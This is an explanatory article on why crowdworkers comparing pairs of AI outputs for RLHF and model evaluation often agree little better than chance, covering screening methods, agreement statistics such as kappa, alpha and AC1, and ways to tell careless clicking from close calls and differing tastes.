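# Why crowdworkers comparing two AI outputs can agree no better than chance

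## How crowdworkers are asked to compare two outputs

Crowdworkers do small tasks for pay through online platforms. In one common task, a worker reads two outputs for the same prompt, at least one of them usually from an AI system, and says which is better. This answer is called a pairwise preference judgement. AI developers train models on these judgements, and researchers use them to decide which of two systems writes better text. Both uses require the answers to depend on the outputs. A simple test is to give the same pair to several workers and see how often their answers match. In some studies, the answers matched barely more often than random clicks would, even though the researchers had screened the workers and checked that they were paying attention.

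Much of this research drew its workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk or from Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for studies. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for work that computers could not yet do (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). It shut the marketplace down on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), so the older findings describe a pool of workers that no longer exists in that form.

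### One comparison from start to finish

A worker sees a prompt and two replies, usually side by side and without the names of the systems that wrote them. Software randomly chooses which reply goes on the left, so that a habit of favouring one side cannot help either system. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main use of such comparisons. Someone writes to a chatbot in a panic about a presentation the next day. One reply curtly tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing a single practice run and deciding which points matter most.

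The worker then marks a point on a multi-point preference scale, which records which reply they prefer and how strongly. The five-point version in Lambert runs from "A much better" through "A better", a tie and "B better" to "B much better". A seven-point version adds "slightly better" on each side. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points, an even number that leaves no midpoint for a tie. Developers often discard the strength afterwards, as Anthropic did when it reduced the eight points to a record of which reply the worker preferred. Many researchers never collect the strength and offer only a forced choice between A and B.

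Pay and time limit how much thought a worker can give. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 1,352 pairs of answers to search queries. Some answers were written by people and some by a language model, and each was about 250 words long. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from documents that a search engine has found.) Five Prolific workers judged each pair by answering seven questions, such as which response was easier to follow and which was better overall. All but the last question allowed a neutral answer. A questionnaire of 15 pairs paid $5.50 and took 25 minutes on average, which comes to $13.20 an hour. Workers therefore spent about 100 seconds on each pair, and a brisk reader needs most of that to read 500 words.

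Other comparison tasks are far smaller. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two machine-written sentences sounded more natural. The sentences had at most about 20 words. Ten workers judged each pair, and each was paid two cents per comparison, which was estimated to take eight seconds.

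### What the answers are for

Using these comparisons for training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) describes four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, workers compare or rank outputs. Second, the developers combine the answers wherever several people judged the same item. Third, they use the results to build a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Scores are usually linked to judgements by the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer one output to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73% for the higher-scoring output. The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, and workers only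 have to pick the better of two answers, which is easier than writing a good one.

Training data often includes only one person's judgement of each comparison. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes how Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model on human comparisons in 2020. Their labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three labellers would have raised that to 77%, but the team chose to cover more summaries instead, collecting about one judgement for each. That can be a sensible way to spend a budget, but it means that nobody can measure agreement on most of the data, and that a careless answer counts as much as a careful one in training the reward model.

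Commercial model developers have also moved away from open platforms for this work. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, professional workers produce the preference data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors, and that a contract of about half a million dollars is considered small. AI systems now supply many preference judgements too, although the leading laboratories still treat human judgements as a competitive advantage. Evidence from Prolific or Mechanical Turk therefore applies to the professional workers' data only to the extent that their tasks and incentives are similar to those on the open platforms.

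To compare systems, researchers count how often each one wins. Gienapp and colleagues used crowdworkers' judgements to rank answers written by people against answers written by a language model. On Arena, a public website, visitors give two models the same prompt and vote for one of the replies or for a tie. A ranking depends only on the totals, whereas a reward model learns from each pair separately, so a rate of stray judgements that is harmless in a ranking can still harm training.

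Both uses usually assume that, for any prompt and any two responses, there is one fixed probability that people prefer the first response to the second. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) spells out this assumption, under which disagreement is noise around that probability and enough judgements will average it out.

### The usual safeguards

Researchers try to reduce noise by screening workers. The most common filter is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that were accepted by the people who set them. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues required more than 98%, and Gienapp and colleagues more than 99%. A newcomer can have a perfect rate after only a few tasks, so researchers commonly also require a minimum number of accepted tasks. The minimum was 10,000 in the Mechanical Turk study of sentences and 500 in the Prolific study of search answers. Researchers also restrict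 workers by country, typically to the United States and Britain, as a rough test of fluent English.

Other checks are built into the task. An attention check is an item that, unlike the real task, has a known right answer, so it can show whether the worker is reading. *Learning the Visualness of Text Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which had workers rate texts on a scale rather than compare outputs, included items that told the worker to give a particular score regardless of the text. It discarded all the work of anyone who missed one. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) used checks in a comparison, a preference test of animated characters. Some videos contained an instruction to report them as broken, and some trials showed the same video twice, so the right answer was that there was no difference. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring*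 (2020) had workers compare two stories and answer true-or-false questions about them, such as whether the protagonist was a child. It collected replacements for the 15 per cent of responses that failed.

A gold pair tests workers with what looks like any other comparison, except that one output is clearly better. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), workers had to pick the better chatbot reply in four such pairs before they could begin the main task, and they had two tries. Some researchers also set a minimum time. Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire that a worker finished in under ten minutes and gave it to someone else.

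### Careful studies with agreement near zero

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, applied most of these safeguards. They showed readers two excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, and required them to choose one. The 516 general readers came from Prolific. All had a college degree, were native-born residents of the United States or Britain, and had a 100% approval rate. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. They also asked readers to explain every choice in two or three sentences, and removed anyone who had used AI to write the explanations.

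The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance if the answers had nothing to do with the excerpts. When the AI models worked from instructions and sample passages alone, the general readers' agreement was 0.08 on which excerpt was better written and 0.10 on which better caught the author's style. Both scores are slightly above chance but far below what we would expect from people who see the same difference in quality.

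Agreement was somewhat higher in the search-answer study. Gienapp and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and falls below 0 when people agree less often than chance. It averaged 0.19 over the seven questions. On 290 of the pairs it averaged −0.07, but the researchers had selected those pairs because they lacked a majority vote on most questions, so agreement was bound to be low. It is more telling that three members of the research team then judged 30 of these pairs themselves and reached only 0.03.

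### Random clicking, close calls and split tastes

Agreement can be no better than chance for three different reasons. Workers may click at random, without regard to the two outputs. The pair may be a close call, so similar in quality that attentive judges waver and might answer differently if they saw it again. Or tastes may be split, with attentive people having stable but opposite preferences. For example, some readers panicking about the presentation want the curt reply, others want the sympathetic one, and all of them would give the same answer next week.

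The two studies explain the low agreement differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected little agreement from general readers, because people's tastes in literature differ. They also showed that the excerpts could be told apart, since 28 readers from leading creative-writing programmes judged the same pairs and reached a kappa of 0.41 on quality and 0.58 on style. But these readers had similar training, and they earned $75 or more for ten comparisons while the Prolific readers earned about $15 an hour, so greater effort may explain part of the gap. The written reasons make purely random clicking unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against close calls, since someone who finds two excerpts equally good can still write two sentences defending either.

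Gienapp and colleagues point to weak workers and close calls as reasons for low agreement. When they removed roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers, alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.41. But the scores came from a statistical model that estimates competence from the pattern of everyone's answers, so a worker with unusual but sincere taste can get a low score. Their evidence on close calls is better. The experts chose the neutral answer more often than the crowd did, which suggests that many crowdworkers who saw no difference picked a side anyway.

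Each of these explanations calls for a different remedy. If workers click at random, a researcher can screen more strictly, pay for more time or delete those workers' answers. These measures help little when the choice is close and workers are already doing their best. Allowing a tie, asking a narrower question or collecting more judgements can help in that case, and sometimes it is sensible to conclude that the two outputs are about equally good. When workers' tastes differ, extra judgements only measure the split more exactly, and filtering out people who disagree with the majority removes the minority's preference from the data. The developer has to record the split and decide what to do about it. Coyne therefore argues that agreement is a fair test of workers who apply the designers' standard or report a fact, but not of workers who represent a population.

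Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* for excluding or downweighting answers with no preference behind them, treating preferences that people make up on the spot with caution, and keeping genuine differences as a training signal. They also note that one worker may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will then answer consistently, and the two will keep disagreeing as if their tastes differed, even though the disagreement comes from the wording of the question.

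Low agreement between workers doesn't mean that their average judgement is wrong. Chakrabarty and colleagues repeated their comparison with AI models that they had trained further on each author's books. Kappa among the general readers was still only 0.12 for writing quality, yet the researchers estimated that those readers chose the AI excerpt 70% of the time. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues deliberately built worse versions of one sentence generator, so they knew in advance which system should win. Against a very poor version, kappa was 0.69, and about 19 judgements from different workers were enough to identify the better system with 99.9% confidence. Against a slightly weakened version, kappa fell to 0.38 in one run and 0.27 in another. The workers still favoured the better system, but reaching the same confidence took about 280 judgements in the first run and 360 in the second. In the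 second run, a fifth of the simulated evaluations used all 500 pairs without reaching a verdict. More judgements can make up for disagreement only if the workers' errors favour neither output. If most workers lean towards the longer reply, a bias that Lambert lists among the known faults of preference data, collecting more judgements will only increase confidence in a biased result.

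## What agreement chance alone would produce

Two workers who never read the outputs will still give the same answer some of the time. How often depends on the number of options and how evenly the workers use them. Agreement of 50% is what random clicking would produce on a forced choice between A and B, but it is more than three times what random clicking would produce on a seven-point scale. Interpreting an agreement figure therefore requires working out the chance rate first.

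### Random clicks on a graded scale

Suppose each worker picks at random from k equally likely options. Whatever one worker picks, another has a 1/k chance of picking it too. Two workers give the same answer 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 14.3% of the time on a seven-point scale. Three workers all give the same answer 1/k² of the time, which is 4% on a five-point scale.

Researchers who find exact matching too strict often count answers within one point of each other as agreement. On a k-point scale, two workers can combine their answers in k² ways. The answers are equal in k of these and one point apart in 2(k − 1), for a total of 3k − 2. If all combinations are equally likely, chance agreement is (3k − 2)/k², or 52% on a five-point scale and 38.8% on a seven-point scale.

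Agreement can also be measured by ignoring strength and counting only whether both workers favoured A, both favoured B or both called a tie. A five-point scale has two answers for A, one for a tie and two for B, so two workers who click at random agree 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 36% of the time. On a seven-point scale they agree (3/7)² + (1/7)² + (3/7)² = 38.8% of the time, and on an eight-point scale with no tie, 50%.

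Real crowds share favourite answers, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If workers ignore the outputs but like the middle of a five-point scale, they might choose the options 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% of the time. The chance that two of them match exactly is the sum of the squared shares, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.26, or 26%. That sum is smallest when workers use every option equally.

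| Scale | Exact match | Within one point | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, used equally | 20% | 52% | 36% |
| Seven points, used equally | 14.3% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Five points, middle favoured | 26% | 66% | 34% |

These calculations assume that workers choose independently, which may not be true if they share a habit. Suppose two hurried workers always click the left-hand reply. If everyone sees a given pair in the same order, the two will agree on every pair without reading either reply. If the order also varies from pair to pair, and the researcher records which system won, their answers will look like perfectly matched judgements. Shuffling the order separately for each worker brings their agreement back to 50%.

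### Scores that subtract chance

Most published agreement scores have the same form:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is raw agreement and C is chance agreement. It measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible. If workers use two options equally often, C is 50%, and a kappa of 0.08 means that they match 54% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues reported that kappa for general readers judging which excerpt was better written.

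Cohen's kappa compares two workers. To get the chance agreement C, a researcher multiplies the two workers' shares of answers for each option and adds up the products. Fleiss' kappa allows more workers, provided that every pair of outputs gets the same number of judgements. If m of the n workers judging a pair of outputs chose a given option, then m(m − 1) of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of workers agree on that option. Adding up these fractions over the options and averaging over all the pairs of outputs gives the observed agreement P. To get C, the researcher pools everyone's answers, squares each option's share and adds up the squares.

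Neither score accounts for the order of the options. Both count "A much better" against "A better" as a complete disagreement, just like "A much better" against "B much better". Weighted kappa fixes this by giving partial credit for answers that are close. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the two usual versions. The linear version sets the penalty at the number of points between two answers, and the quadratic version squares that number. Weighted kappa is 1 − D/E, where D is the average penalty for the workers' answers and E is the average penalty expected by chance.

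Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of workers and with missing answers, which suits crowdsourcing, where few workers judge every pair. To calculate E, a researcher pools all the answers, ignoring who gave them, and averages the penalty for disagreement over every possible pairing of two answers.

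An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Two workers judge ten pairs on a five-point scale, where 1 is "A much better", 3 is a tie and 5 is "B much better".

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Second worker | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The two workers match exactly on pairs 5 and 6, so their observed agreement, P, is 20%. Each used the five options 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is 26%. Cohen's kappa is (0.20 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) = −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

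Eight pairs have a gap of one point and two have no gap, so D for alpha with squared penalties is 0.8. The pool holds 20 answers (two 1s, four 2s, eight 3s, four 4s and two 5s), and the average squared gap between any two of them is 2.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.8/2.53 = 0.68. Alpha penalizes one-point gaps less than larger ones, while unweighted kappa treats all disagreements the same. Weighted kappa is 0.33 with linear penalties and 0.67 with quadratic ones.

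The choice of penalty also changes alpha in less contrived data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a table of four observers and twelve items. Alpha is 0.74 if the answers are treated as unordered labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers. To interpret an alpha reported for a multi-point preference scale, readers therefore need to know which penalty was used.

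### Two ideas of chance

Kappa and alpha take chance agreement from the answers that workers gave. The older alternative assumes that all k options are equally likely, so that C is always 1/k. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed a score of this kind in 1954 and called it S:

S = (kP − 1) / (k − 1)

Researchers have since reintroduced the same calculation as Randolph's kappa and as PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa.

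The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose workers in the crowd that favours the middle give the same answer 24% of the time. That is more than the 20% expected if they used every option equally, so S is positive (0.05), but less than the 26% expected from how often they actually use each option, so kappa is negative (−0.03). Krippendorff's simplest example shows a similar gap. Two observers give the same yes-or-no answer on six items out of ten, but 14 of their 20 answers are "no", so S is 0.20 and alpha is only 0.095.

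In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to prefer the observed frequencies. People who are unsure tend to choose certain answers, such as the middle of a five-point scale. Under the equal-use baseline, workers who all choose "about the same" because they are unsure appear to agree more than chance would produce, even if they would have given that answer for any pair.

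Cohen's kappa also keeps each person's habits separate, while alpha pools them, so the two are not quite equivalent for two people and unordered labels, although James treats them as if they were. If one worker always answers A and another always answers B, they never match. Cohen's kappa is 0, because two people with those habits could not have matched. Alpha is close to −1, because the pool is half A and half B, and answers drawn from it would match about half the time. Neither worker has read anything, so a score far below zero does not prove that people read the outputs and disagreed.

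Krippendorff explains that alpha is 0 when observers cannot tell the items apart or when they assign answers at random, so we can't tell from an alpha of 0 whether the two outputs were hard to distinguish or the crowdworkers clicked at random.

### High raw agreement with a low score

When nearly all the answers are the same, workers can agree most of the time and still score close to zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox in 1990. The table below shows two invented sets of 100 pairs, where two workers must choose A or B for each pair. In both sets, the workers agree on 90 pairs, and each worker chooses A in five of the ten disagreements. In the balanced set, they agree on A 45 times and on B 45 times. In the skewed set, they agree on A 90 times and never on B.

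| Score | Balanced answers | Skewed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa or alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| S (also called PABAK) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the skewed set, each worker chose A 95% of the time. Two workers who chose A at that rate without reading the outputs would agree on 90.5% of pairs, so 90% agreement is slightly below chance.

This happens often in real data. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa was 0.067. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 for sets of items where one of two annotators always gave the same answer. Kappa has to be zero in that case. If one person always answers "correct", raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the other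 person's share of "correct" answers, so the difference between them, which is kappa's numerator, is zero.

Ordered scales have the same problem when all the items get similar ratings. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored the coherence of machine-written justifications from 0 to 10. Alpha was −0.043, although 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other.

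In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained in-house annotators rated each AI answer on six qualities. For conciseness, all three gave the same rating 88% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15. For completeness, all three agreed less often, 67% of the time, but alpha was higher, at 0.47. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the 0.15, because the annotators passed more than 97% of the attention checks.

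None of these four studies used pairwise preference judgements, but the same arithmetic applies to any task in which raters give one answer most of the time. In pairwise comparisons, this happens when raters almost always prefer the same system or call most pairs a tie.

### The alternatives to kappa

The simplest response is to use S, which depends only on raw agreement and the number of options. *RupeeBias* (2026) reported PABAK, a form of S, because its validators accepted nearly all of the translations they checked, which made kappa uninformative. But S rises with the number of options offered, even if nobody uses them. Workers who match 60% of the time score 0.20 on a forced choice between two outputs. If the researcher adds three options that everyone ignores, the same answers score 0.50.

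Gwet's AC1 has a different estimate of chance agreement, for which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula:

C = [the sum of p(1 − p) over all the options] / (k − 1)

where p is the share of all answers that went to an option. As answers become more skewed, this C falls, whereas kappa's C rises. A version for ordered scales, AC2, adds partial credit. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists AC1's lower sensitivity to skew as an advantage, but warns that its values cannot be compared with kappa's. The usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial" or "almost perfect", therefore do not apply to it. Even for kappa there is no settled standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable, while *AdversaBench* describes 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

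AC1 and S are worse than kappa and alpha at detecting random clicking. If two workers each click A 95% of the time without reading, S would be 0.81 and AC1 would be 0.90, while kappa and alpha would be near zero.

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that supports the alternatives. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had set the lengths. They designed the task so that people would guess only between the two longest bars. Two people guessing were then as likely to match on the right bar as on the wrong one, so doubling the number of wrong matches gave the true amount of chance agreement. The researchers assembled 384 sets of 100 from 9,950 pairs of ratings, varying the number of options, the skew and the difficulty.

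True agreement beyond chance averaged 0.56. S also averaged 0.56 and AC1 averaged 0.60, but Cohen's kappa and alpha averaged 0.24. In the most skewed sets, kappa and alpha fell to about 0.04 while true agreement stayed at 0.56. Raw agreement was too high by 13 points on average, but it best predicted which sets were more reliable, accounting for 84% of the variation in true agreement, compared with 31% for kappa and alpha. Chance agreement depended mostly on difficulty, rising from 2% on the easiest bars to 38% on the hardest.

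Zhao and colleagues argue that kappa is too low because its baseline assumes raters guess on every item, whereas honest raters guess only when they are stuck. That is a good reason not to use kappa to estimate how often honest workers guess. It is a weaker objection when the question is whether workers clicked at random throughout, because guessing on every item is the hypothesis being tested. The bars also had a right answer, so the experiment cannot show how the scores behave when raters' tastes differ.

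The meaning of a skew in preference judgements depends on what the labels stand for. Suppose A in the skewed set means "the reply from system X", and the software shuffled the order separately for each worker. Random clickers would choose X about half the time, so a 95% share is strong evidence that workers responded to the outputs. Kappa does not reflect this evidence, because it measures only whether workers agree about the exceptions. If A means "the left-hand reply", the same 95% share suggests a habit of clicking left, and a kappa near zero is an appropriate warning.

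The choice of labels can create the paradox or remove it. If A is system X in the skewed set, randomly renaming the replies in each pair "response 1" and "response 2" turns the 90 agreements on X into about 45 on each label. The set now matches the balanced one, and kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.80 although no one changed an answer. A researcher comparing two systems should therefore say how the answers were coded, and report the raw agreement and each system's share of the votes along with kappa.

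### Could the result be luck?

Even with the right baseline, agreement in a small study can fall above or below it by accident. If two random clickers judge 100 pairs with two options, their expected agreement is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. About 95% of such studies would find agreement between 40% and 60%. Agreement of 55% is only one standard error above chance, and random clickers would reach at least 55% about 18% of the time. On the kappa scale, the standard error is 0.10.

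Agreement of 55% over 100 pairs does not show that the workers were clicking at random. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 65%, and 65% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.3. If the true rate were 55%, a researcher would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling it apart from 50%. With 10,000 pairs, by contrast, agreement of 52% is four standard errors above chance, even though it is only two percentage points higher. James recommends confidence intervals because a p-value shows whether agreement differs from chance but not by how much.

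The simple formula doesn't work when there are several workers, uneven answering habits and partial credit. A permutation test handles all of these. The researcher shuffles each worker's answers among the pairs that worker judged, then recalculates the agreement score. This breaks any link between answers and outputs but preserves how often each worker chose each option. After several thousand shuffles, the researcher counts how many gave a score at least as high as the real one. If fewer than 5% did, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the agreement.

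In the ten-pair example, the second worker's answers can be arranged in 37,800 ways, few enough to check them all. In the real data, the squared gaps between the two workers' answers add up to 8, and only 975 arrangements (2.6%) give a total that low. By this measure, the two workers probably responded to the same thing. A test that counted exact matches would not detect this, since most arrangements produce two or more. The researcher has to choose the measure before seeing the data, because trying several and keeping the best makes a lucky result much more likely.

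A permutation test cannot show that workers agreed for a good reason. If they all prefer the longer reply, their agreement will easily pass the test. It will also pass if they all click left and the two replies in each pair appeared in the same left-right order for everyone.

Selecting which pairs to analyse can also push a score to zero or below, as it did in Gienapp and colleagues' study of search answers. Elangovan and colleagues examined a dataset in which five people labelled how one sentence relates to another, for instance by contradicting it. Alpha was 0.70 overall but 0.04 on the 16% of items where fewer than four of the five labels matched.

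### A worked comparison with four labels

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a chance baseline next to its agreement figures, which few studies do. Three annotators read each pair of AI replies to a social situation, such as an awkward reunion between former colleagues, and chose one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are good or both are poor. The annotators were trained, came from specialist vendors, had detailed guidelines and had to justify each choice, so their results are weak evidence about workers on open platforms.

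Three people choosing among four labels can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. All three agree in 4 of these (6.25%), all three differ in 24 (37.5%), and exactly two agree in the other 36 (56.25%). These percentages are the chance rates if every label is equally likely. Wang and colleagues compared them with the observed rates and concluded that consistency was high, because full agreement was more than six times the chance rate.

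But the annotators used the four labels unequally. A received 39.23% of the votes and B 43.63%, which leaves about 17% for "both good" and "both poor" together. The third column below shows the chance rates recalculated from these shares, given as ranges because the split of that 17% is unknown.

| Outcome | Chance, labels used equally | Chance, labels used as observed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
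| All three agree | 6.25% | 14.5–15% | 39.18% |
| Two agree | 56.25% | 64–68% | 52.54% |
| All three differ | 37.5% | 18–21% | 8.29% |

Full agreement is now a little under three times the chance rate. The gap is still far too large to be luck, because with more than 5,000 scenarios the standard error on the chance figure is about half a percentage point.

These figures can also be compared with studies that report kappa. On average, a pair of annotators agreed on all of the first group and a third of the second, or 39.18 + 52.54/3 = 56.7% of all items. That gives an S of 0.42 and a Fleiss' kappa between 0.31 and 0.32. This kappa is well above the roughly 0.1 for Chakrabarty's general readers, but below the trained readers' scores. Some of the agreement may come from quality control, because expert reviewers checked a sample of each annotator's work and the researchers removed a batch if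 fewer than 75% of the checked items passed.

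## Why different causes give the same low agreement

Suppose a worker must choose between outputs A and B. With probability q the worker reads both before choosing, and otherwise picks one at random. A worker who reads both prefers A with probability p. So q is low when workers are careless, and p is near 0.5 when the choice is close. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to study how a company can check the people it pays for preference judgements.

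A worker can vote for A by judging the pair and preferring A, which has probability qp, or by flipping a coin that lands on A, which has probability (1 − q)/2. Together:

chance of a vote for A = qp + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + q(p − 1/2)

Call this chance v. Two workers who answer independently agree when both vote for A or both vote for B. That has probability v² + (1 − v)², which equals 1/2 + 2(v − 1/2)². Substituting for v gives:

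agreement = 1/2 + 2q²(p − 1/2)²

Only the product of q and p − 1/2 matters, so very different crowds can agree equally often:

| Crowd | q | p | Votes for A | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers read, and A has a slight edge | 1 | 0.66 | 66% | 55.1% |
| Workers skip a fifth of the pairs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 66% | 55.1% |
| Workers skip three-fifths, and A is clearly better | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66% | 55.1% |

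Asking more people about the same pair does not help distinguish the three crowds, because their votes follow the same distribution. Among 25 workers, for instance, a split of 17 to 8 is equally likely in each crowd. Agreement also does not depend on how carelessness is spread among workers. If 40% of workers read everything and the rest read nothing, two workers drawn at random agree as often as they would if everyone read 40% of the pairs.

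The same formula applies when people have stable preferences that differ from each other. If half of people consistently prefer A and half consistently prefer B, p is 0.5 across people and agreement is 50%, the same as for random clicking. A stable split of 66 to 34 again gives 55.1% agreement.

A p of 0.66 can therefore mean that two-thirds of people prefer A, or that each person picks A two-thirds of the time. The second case can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be defensible.

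### What an agreement score can rule out

Agreement does limit how careless a crowd can be. When A and B each get about half the votes overall, chance agreement is 50% and the formula becomes:

κ = q² × the average of (2p − 1)² over the pairs

The average cannot exceed 1, which it reaches only if attentive judges are unanimous on every pair. So q, the share of comparisons that workers actually judge, must be at least the square root of kappa. In the study of machine-written sentences by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues, kappa was 0.69 for comparisons with the very poor version, so workers judged at least 83% of them. If they were as careful when the other system was only slightly worse, most of the fall in kappa there happened because the outputs were closer in quality.

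The formula also helps compare the trained and general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. Suppose the trained readers judged every pair and the general readers had the same tastes. Then q² for the general readers is the ratio of the two groups' kappas for writing quality, 0.08/0.41, so q is 0.44, and they chose at random on the other 56% of comparisons. That seems unlikely, because they wrote reasons for every choice. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in taste or reading skill.

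Vote shares also limit how much workers could be guessing. If workers judge only 40% of pairs and guess on the rest, even a far better output will average no more than 70% of the votes, because half of the guesses go against it. When many workers vote on a pair and 90% of them choose the same output, q, the share of votes based on judgment, is probably about 0.8 or higher for that pair. With only five workers per pair, a unanimous vote can easily be luck.

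### Gold pairs and repeated pairs

A researcher can measure q more directly with gold pairs. Attentive judges nearly always pick the better output on these pairs, so p is close to 1 and workers get about 1/2 + q/2 of them right. If a crowd gets 70% right, q is about 0.4.

It is hard to judge one worker from a handful of gold pairs. A worker with a q of 0.4 will get four out of four right 24% of the time, and a random clicker will do so 6% of the time. Pooled answers are more useful for judging the crowd. If 500 answers from different workers are 70% right, the standard error on q is about 4 percentage points.

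Checking ordinary pairs against an expert works less well. If the expert prefers A with probability e, the worker matches the expert with probability 1/2 + 2q(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2). On a close call, p and e are both near 1/2, so careful and careless workers match the expert about equally often. Liu and colleagues calculated how many pairs a company would have to inspect to tell a fully careful worker from a less careful one, even if it knew the true p for every pair. For three of the four public preference datasets they examined, the number was between 100 and 500. If a worker judges 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check could require inspecting nearly half of them.

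Repeated pairs check a worker's consistency without needing an expert or a right answer. The researcher shows the worker the same two outputs again later, with left and right swapped. Without the swap, someone who always clicks left would seem perfectly consistent. Swapping the sides makes that worker choose a different output on every repeat and score 0%, well below the 50% expected from random clicking.

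To see what repeats measure, give each worker a personal probability t of preferring A when attentive. The average of t across workers is p. If attention on the second showing is independent of attention on the first:

same answer on a repeat = 1/2 + 2q² × the average of (t − 1/2)²

The rate at which workers agree with themselves, minus the rate at which they agree with each other, is 2q² times the variance of t. This difference is zero if all workers have the same t and positive if their tastes differ. The table gives the results each cause would produce with unlimited data.

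| Cause | Agreement between workers | Gold pairs right | Same answer on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Evenly matched outputs, attentive workers | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Tastes split evenly, attentive workers | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A has a slight edge (q = 1, p = 0.66) | 55.1% | 100% | 55.1% |
| Tastes split 66 to 34, attentive workers | 55.1% | 100% | 100% |
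| Everyone judges 40% of pairs (p = 0.9) | 55.1% | 70% | 55.1% |
| 40% of workers judge every pair (p = 0.9), the rest none | 55.1% | 70% | 62.8% |

These causes occur together in real crowds, and the formulas can help separate them. Suppose workers get 90% of gold pairs right, repeat 70% of their answers and agree with each other 52% of the time. The gold pairs give a q of 0.8. The repeat rate gives an average (t − 1/2)² of 0.20/(2 × 0.64), or 0.156, so an attentive worker typically picks their own favourite about 90% of the time. The same calculation with the 52% agreement rate gives (p − 1/2)² = 0.016, so the population splits about 62 to 38. Most of the disagreement in this invented crowd comes from taste, even though agreement is almost at chance.

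### How these checks can mislead

Attention varies within a session. A worker may read the first 10 of 40 pairs carefully and click through the rest. If all the gold pairs come at the start, this worker gets every one right, but if they are spread evenly, the worker scores about 62% on them. When everyone sees the pairs in the same order and tires towards the end, agreement falls on the last pairs, which then look like close calls. Shuffling the order for each worker prevents this.

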